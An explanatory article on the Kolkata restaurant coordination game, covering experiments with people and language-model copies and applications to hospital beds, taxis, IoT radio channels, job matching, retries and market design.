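Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested the theory on such labels. They had 80 people play 18 games in which both players tried to choose the same box and 18 in which they tried to choose different ones, with four or eight boxes. They paid both players £5 if they succeeded in a game drawn at random from each set. Another 200 people played hide-and-seek. The results gave little support to the theory's predictions of how often people would choose the odd box across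 these games.

A mild shared preference only slightly raises a pair's chance of colliding. If 40% of people choose one of four boxes and 20% choose each of the others, two players collide 28% of the time instead of 25%. In a large city, if a tenth of the customers went to one famous restaurant and the rest chose at random, the utilisation fraction would fall from 63% to 59%.

### Copies of the same language model

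Two copies of one language model are more like the identical players of the theory than any two people are. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games with two to ten options and no communication in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* They told each copy that its opponent was the same model, showed it the payoffs and had it give a probability for every option. In the MAD Chairs test, by contrast, one model chose for all the players. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best. A score of 0 matches the symmetric Nash equilibrium, or the worst such equilibrium if there are several.

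Averaged over seven types of game, almost every model scored above 0 at every number of options. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.26 with two options and 0.50 with ten. But in the anti-coordination games, several of the smaller open-weight models did much worse than chance, with Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scoring below −0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two larger commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86.

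In the simplest such game, with two equally good options and payoffs of 1 for differing and 0 for matching, a score of −0.5 means that the copies differ a quarter of the time instead of half. This happens when each copy chooses the same favourite option with a probability of about 85%. A model that chose each option with a probability of 50% would score 0.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the collisions to identical players reasoning alike. If one copy finds an argument for option A, the other probably does too. This helps in games where the two need to match, and several of the models that failed at anti-coordination did well in them. When the two need to differ, any argument for a particular option leads both copies to it, so a copy that knows its opponent is identical should randomise.

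Sinishaw and colleagues say that the copies had no player number or other signal to break the tie, but they queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. GPT-5.6 Luna scored far above 0 on average, which copies with exactly the same information could not do. The stronger models may have used the player numbers, or their positions in the payoff table, to split up. If so, the experiment measures how well a model uses a small difference between itself and its copy, and it doesn't show that identical players can beat random choice.

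The study also ran games with four to six players in two teams, but only with the open-weight models. In the congestion game, where payoffs fall as more players use the same resource, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5 with two options, while most of the others scored below 0. With three options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B also scored slightly below 0.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found another case in which models relied too much on being identical. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and her partner, Bob, must guess which. They gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, whose meaning they haven't agreed on, or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, paid about 75% of the time. When told that Bob was an identical copy, it paid only about 5% of the time and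 otherwise turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal was useless.

Collisions also depend on which options a model favours. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions where players succeed by giving the same answer. It measured the chance that two players choose the same option, which is also the chance that they collide in a game where players want to differ. When simply told to pick an answer, the models gave matching answers more often than people did. If they chose restaurants in the same way, they would collide more often than people.

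Aharon and colleagues did not test whether people and language models avoid one another better than chance, since none of their main experiments rewards players for choosing different options. Their closest experiment is a bargaining game on a board, in which two players each say who should get each disk, and both are penalized if they disagree. The players sit in different places, so the obvious rule that each takes the nearest disks helps them agree. GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that follows this rule, and disagreed with its human opponents less often than most of the other strategies did.

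## Why does the game matter for allocating resources?

In the Kolkata game, adding supply doesn't work well as a remedy for shortage. Even with a meal for everyone, random choice leaves 368 out of 1,000 customers hungry and as many restaurants empty. Opening another 1,000 restaurants would still leave 213 people hungry, with 1,213 restaurants empty. Both the shortage and the waste occur because customers choose without knowing where the others are going.

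A planner who sees unmet demand should check for idle capacity of the same kind. If there is plenty, changing how people are matched with places may help more than adding capacity, but if there is none, the problem is ordinary scarcity. Researchers have applied the game to hospitals, taxis and wireless devices, and economists use the same arithmetic to study jobs.

### Hospital beds

In the hospital example from Ghosh and colleagues, every district has a hospital with beds, but patients travel to hospitals with a better reputation and compete there with the local patients. Some are not treated in time, while beds near their homes stay empty. Ghosh and colleagues give no admissions data for this illustration.

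Hospitals have many beds, so random variation in patients' choices leaves few of them empty, about 6% with 50 beds each. Many more go unused when patients agree on which hospitals are better. Suppose treatment is worth 3 at half of the hospitals and 2 at the rest, and the hospitals are so large that random variation doesn't matter. Patients spread out until both kinds offer the same expected value, with 1.5 patients per bed at the better hospitals and 0.5 at the others. A patient at a better hospital then has a two-thirds chance of a bed worth 3, which on average equals a certain bed worth 2.

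The better hospitals turn away a third of their patients, while half of the beds at the other hospitals are empty. Overall, 75% of beds are in use. With one bed per hospital, the figure would be 59%, so having more beds per hospital reduces the share of empty beds by less than half.

Unlike the restaurants in the game, real hospitals admit urgent cases first instead of drawing lots, and they can transfer a patient to a hospital with a free bed. The example fits best where nobody arranges transfers and patients choose by reputation.

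### Drivers looking for passengers

Martin and Karaenke (2017) report in *The Vehicle for Hire Problem* that taxis stand idle 25–50% of the time in most cities with data, while in other cities about one passenger in three waits more than 20 minutes. They model this as a Kolkata game in which drivers are the customers and passengers are the meals.

In Martin and Karaenke's simulations, 1,000 drivers serve 1,000 passengers scattered over 200 districts, an average of five per district. Each driver picks a passenger and drives to the passenger's district. If another driver has already taken that passenger, the driver can pick up anyone still waiting there. A ride is worth 1 minus its cost. Half of the cost is the same for every driver and half depends on the driver's distance. They ran each experiment a million times. The table compares their results with those for the same rules in the restaurant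 game.

| What drivers do | Drivers who get a passenger | Same rule in the restaurant game |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic crowd avoiding | 93.8% | 80% |
| Choose a passenger at random | 83.0% | 63% |
| Return once after a ride, then try for the best passenger | 73.9% | 77% |
| Try for the best passenger after every ride | 57.0% | 43% |
| Go only where passengers were left over | 49.7% | 46% |
| Always head for their own favourite | 30.6% | Almost 0 |

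Martin and Karaenke conclude that all the rules they took from the restaurant papers work better with districts. However, the rule of returning once does not do better if its result with districts is compared with the 77% that Chakrabarti and colleagues reported.

With random choice, 83% of drivers find a passenger, up from 63%, because districts pool passengers. The formula for restaurants with five meals each gives almost the same figure, 82.5%. But this method requires drivers to know where the demand is, because a driver who picks a passenger at random is twice as likely to go to a district with ten passengers as to one with five. If drivers picked a district at random instead, only 75% would find a passenger, according to a new calculation.

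Drivers do worst when they all go for their best fare, because half of each fare's cost is the same for every driver and so their favourites overlap. Martin and Karaenke also tried telling drivers how many others shared their favourite district. If those drivers outnumbered the passengers there, some went elsewhere, so that the expected number who stayed matched the number of passengers. When those who left chose another passenger at random, 77% of all drivers got a ride, but only 37% did when they went to their second choice, because the second choices overlapped too.

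Drivers probably would not stick to crowd avoiding. That strategy gives the highest average payoff, 0.469, but only because so many drivers get a ride. Drivers who return once and then try for the best passenger average 0.457 with far fewer rides, so their average ride is worth 0.62, compared with 0.50 for crowd avoiders. A crowd avoider would see better fares going to others and might well go after them.

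Martin and Karaenke used no data from real fleets and kept demand equal to supply in every round. They acknowledge that real passengers leave after their ride, and that a driver who has just crossed the city can't return to the same district for free. Both of these facts weaken the case for crowd avoiding, which relies on drivers returning to a district where they found a passenger last time.

### Devices sharing radio channels

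The Internet of Things consists of sensors, meters and other devices that send short messages to a base station, often at unpredictable times. Taehyeun Park and Walid Saad modelled the devices' competition for radio channels as a Kolkata game in a 2017 conference paper, and Park's *Distributed Wireless Resource Management in the Internet of Things* (2020) describes the model in detail. The devices are the customers, and the restaurants are resource blocks, slices of the channel that can each carry one message at a time. If two devices use the same block, both messages fail, which is the harsher collision rule.

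Park simulated 1,000 or 2,000 devices in a square 20 metres wide. Each had a message to send 1% of the time, so on average 10 or 20 devices competed for five blocks.

This scarcity changes the equilibria. A device that collides can't gain by moving to another block in use, because it would collide there too. Any arrangement that uses every block is therefore an equilibrium, even one with four devices on every block, where no message gets through. Since every device with a message has to transmit, at best four messages get through on four blocks and all the others collide on the fifth, so 80% of the blocks carry a successful message. In the Kolkata game, by contrast, every pure equilibrium is efficient.

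Park's devices learn by watching their neighbours:

1. Each device checks what happened to the messages that nearby devices sent in the previous time slot.
2. If any of them failed, it picks at random among the blocks it likes no better than the ones those devices used.
3. If they all succeeded, it picks among the blocks it likes at least as much as theirs.

With 10 messages, this rule put 28.8% of the blocks to good use, against 27% for random choice. With 20 messages, it put 27.1% to good use, against about 7% for random choice by the slotted ALOHA formula. The rule helps most when the network is crowded, though the share of blocks put to good use remains far below 80%.

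The devices did best with a sensing range of about three metres. With a much wider range, they did worse than random choice. A device that senses a large area nearly always detects a failure somewhere, so all the devices switch to the blocks they rank lowest and collide there.

Park also simulated 50 devices that shared 50 blocks and all transmitted in every slot. When noise destroyed 1% of the messages, devices using a version of crowd avoiding kept 98% of the blocks in good use, compared with 37% for random choice. When noise destroyed 5%, the share fell from 98% to 88%, because a device can't tell noise from a collision and sometimes leaves a block that it has to itself.

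### Unemployed workers and unfilled jobs

Suppose that U unemployed workers each apply to one of V vacancies at random, and each employer with any applicants hires one. The workers correspond to the customers in the game, and the vacancies to the restaurants. In a large market, the number of hires is close to V(1 − e^(−U/V)). With as many workers as vacancies, about 37% of the workers stay unemployed and about 37% of the jobs stay vacant, even though every worker could do every job.

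Economists use a formula called a matching function to relate hires to unemployment and vacancies. *Looking into the Black Box* (Petrongolo and Pissarides, 2001) surveys the mechanisms that could lie behind it and reports that none has won general acceptance. A simple Cobb-Douglas function fits the data of several countries well. It is A·U^a·V^(1−a), where U is unemployment, V is vacancies, and A measures how well the market brings people and jobs together. In this formula, doubling both unemployment and vacancies doubles hires.

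Random application also has this property in a large market, but the percentage effect of extra workers on hires shrinks as the ratio of workers to vacancies rises, whereas in a Cobb-Douglas function it stays constant. When there are as many unemployed workers as vacancies, 1% more workers lead to 0.58% more hires, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with a = 0.58. When there are twice as many workers as vacancies, the increase is only 0.31%. With 1,000 vacancies, raising the number of unemployed workers from 1,000 to 2,000 increases hires by 37%, and raising it again to 4,000 adds only 14%. The Cobb-Douglas function would add 49% each time.

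Random application alone also explains lasting unemployment poorly. If the workers who miss out keep applying to the jobs that are still open, about 2% of them remain unemployed after four rounds. For unemployment to persist, jobs must keep ending while new ones open. The formula also does not specify whether a round takes a week or several months, which determines how much unemployment it can explain.

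*Pricing and Matching with Frictions* (Burdett, Shi and Wright, 2001) helps explain why workers might apply at random. In the symmetric equilibrium of its model of buyers and sellers, similar sellers post the same price and buyers choose among them at random. Cason and Noussair based their laboratory market on this model.

Burdett, Shi and Wright find that doubling the size of a small market less than doubles its trade. Two buyers and two sellers make 1.5 trades on average, while four of each make 2.73 instead of 3. As the market grows, doubling its size comes closer to doubling its trade.

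The working-paper version, *Pricing with frictions*, reports that the effect of extra supply also depends on whether it comes from new sellers or existing ones. Suppose 1,000 buyers visit 1,000 sellers with one unit each and buy 632 units. If 1,000 more such sellers open, sales rise to 787. If the existing sellers each stock a second unit instead, sales rise to 896. A matching function based only on the numbers of job seekers and jobs would give the same result whether the jobs were spread across many small employers or concentrated in a few large ones. Burdett, Shi and Wright argue that the standard matching function is misspecified.

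### Prices and tastes

All meals in the Kolkata game cost the same, whereas real sellers can charge more for what everyone wants. Suppose again that half of the meals are worth 3 and half are worth 2, at restaurants that serve one meal each. If the better restaurants charge 1 more, customers find both kinds equally attractive and are equally likely to choose any restaurant. The utilisation fraction then rises from 59% to 63%, but no further, because posted prices that everyone sees don't determine which of two identical customers should go where.

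In economic theory, markets can do much better than this. Under certain conditions, they reach an allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Chakraborti and colleagues note that these conditions are restrictive, since they include perfect competition and a market for every good people care about. They add that the theory doesn't explain how a market reaches equilibrium. The Kolkata game is about the stage before equilibrium, when customers are still finding out where the others are going.

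Different tastes help for the same reason as prices, and have the same limit. If customers' favourite restaurants are spread evenly and independently, sending everyone to their favourite is the same as random choice and fills 63% of the restaurants. Similarly, in Martin and Karaenke's simulations, chasing the best fare became almost as good as choosing at random as the drivers' costs became more individual.

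### How much does a second try help?

In the standard game, each customer can try only one restaurant per lunch break. Kastampolidou, Papalitsas and Andronikos (2021), in *DKPRG or how to succeed in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant game*, object that this makes sense only if every restaurant is far from all the others. When many restaurants are scattered over a city at random, some will be close together, and a customer who isn't served at one could walk to another nearby.

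In their version, each customer plans a route through the restaurants, weighing distance against personal taste. This is a form of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of places. Customers follow their routes until they eat or have made m stops. The next day, those who ate go straight back to the same restaurant, and the others plan a new route through the restaurants that stayed empty.

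Kastampolidou and colleagues calculate that, with m stops, a share 1 − e^(−tm) of the customers eat on day t. With two stops, 86.5% eat on the first day and 98% on the second. With three stops, 95% eat on the first day.

These figures are too high for the game as they describe it. Their proof counts a restaurant as empty after two stops only if it is neither the first nor the second stop on anyone's route. But customers who eat at their first stop never make a second. If Amit eats at restaurant 1 and restaurant 3 was next on his route, the formula counts restaurant 3 as visited, although Amit never goes there.

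In a large city, only the 37% of customers who missed out go on to a second restaurant, and most of them find it taken. Each stop reduces the share of empty restaurants from w to w·e^(−w), the same reduction as each day when customers returned to a restaurant that had served them and otherwise tried another. Two stops therefore fill 74.5% of restaurants. With three customers and three restaurants, the correct figure is 87%, while the published formula gives 96%.

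The published figures are correct for a slightly different game, in which customers who aren't served can see which restaurants are still empty before they choose another. The table compares the two games for a large city on the first day.

| Restaurants a customer can try | Without knowing which are empty | Seeing which are still empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 74.5% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 95.0% |

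A second try therefore adds 11 percentage points without live information and 23 with it. Repeating the process improves both results. Suppose customers get two tries a day, those who ate keep their places, and the rest start the next day with a list of the empty restaurants. Then 93.5% eat on the second day, even if they can't see what happens during lunch.

The calculation also assumes that every route is equally likely. Labourers starting from the same building site would probably rank the same nearby restaurants highest, unless their tastes differed a great deal, so they would collide more often.

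### What a designer can change

Publishing how crowded each restaurant was yesterday takes little effort, but it can do harm if everyone reacts in the same way. Park's devices likewise did worse when they had too much information. Live information is safer because customers can avoid restaurants that are already taken. It takes more work, since every restaurant has to report as soon as someone sits down, and several customers may still head for the same empty restaurant.

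**Retries** take the designer almost no effort but place a considerable burden on customers. With two blind tries, 37% of the labourers walk to a second restaurant, and only three in ten of them eat there. The rest are late for work and still hungry. With live information, more than six in ten of those who walk on get a meal.

Pooling capacity by merging 1,000 restaurants with one meal each into 200 with five meals each would raise the utilisation fraction under random choice from 63% to 82.5%. But the average distance to the nearest restaurant would more than double, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of restaurants. Larger taxi districts would likewise mean longer drives to each passenger. Pooling also does little to reduce the effect of rankings, as the hospital example showed.

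When customers book one after another, each can see which meals are left, so every meal can be taken. But people don't always turn up. If one in ten stays away and nobody takes the free place, 90% of the restaurants are used, which is still more than two blind tries achieve. Booking also gives the best places to whoever books first, so customers without a phone would get the worst meals day after day.

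A planner who assigns people to places can fill every place at once, provided that the planner knows what is available and people follow instructions. Assignment helps more when places are scarce. In Park's study, when 50 devices had 50 blocks and there was little noise, crowd avoiding already put 98% of the blocks to good use. When 200 devices shared too few blocks, the average age of the base station's data was about 6 if the base station scheduled the devices and 145 if the devices used crowd avoiding, even with full information about one another.

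Park nevertheless doubts that central scheduling suits every network, because the base station must direct every device. Partial assignment is also possible, as in a dining club. Ride-hailing companies face a legal limit as well as a technical one. Martin and Karaenke point out that their drivers are self-employed and decide for themselves where to wait, so the companies have to rely on measures such as higher fares at busy times. Martin and Karaenke expect that an operator of self-driving cars could use past demand to send each car where it is likely to find a passenger.
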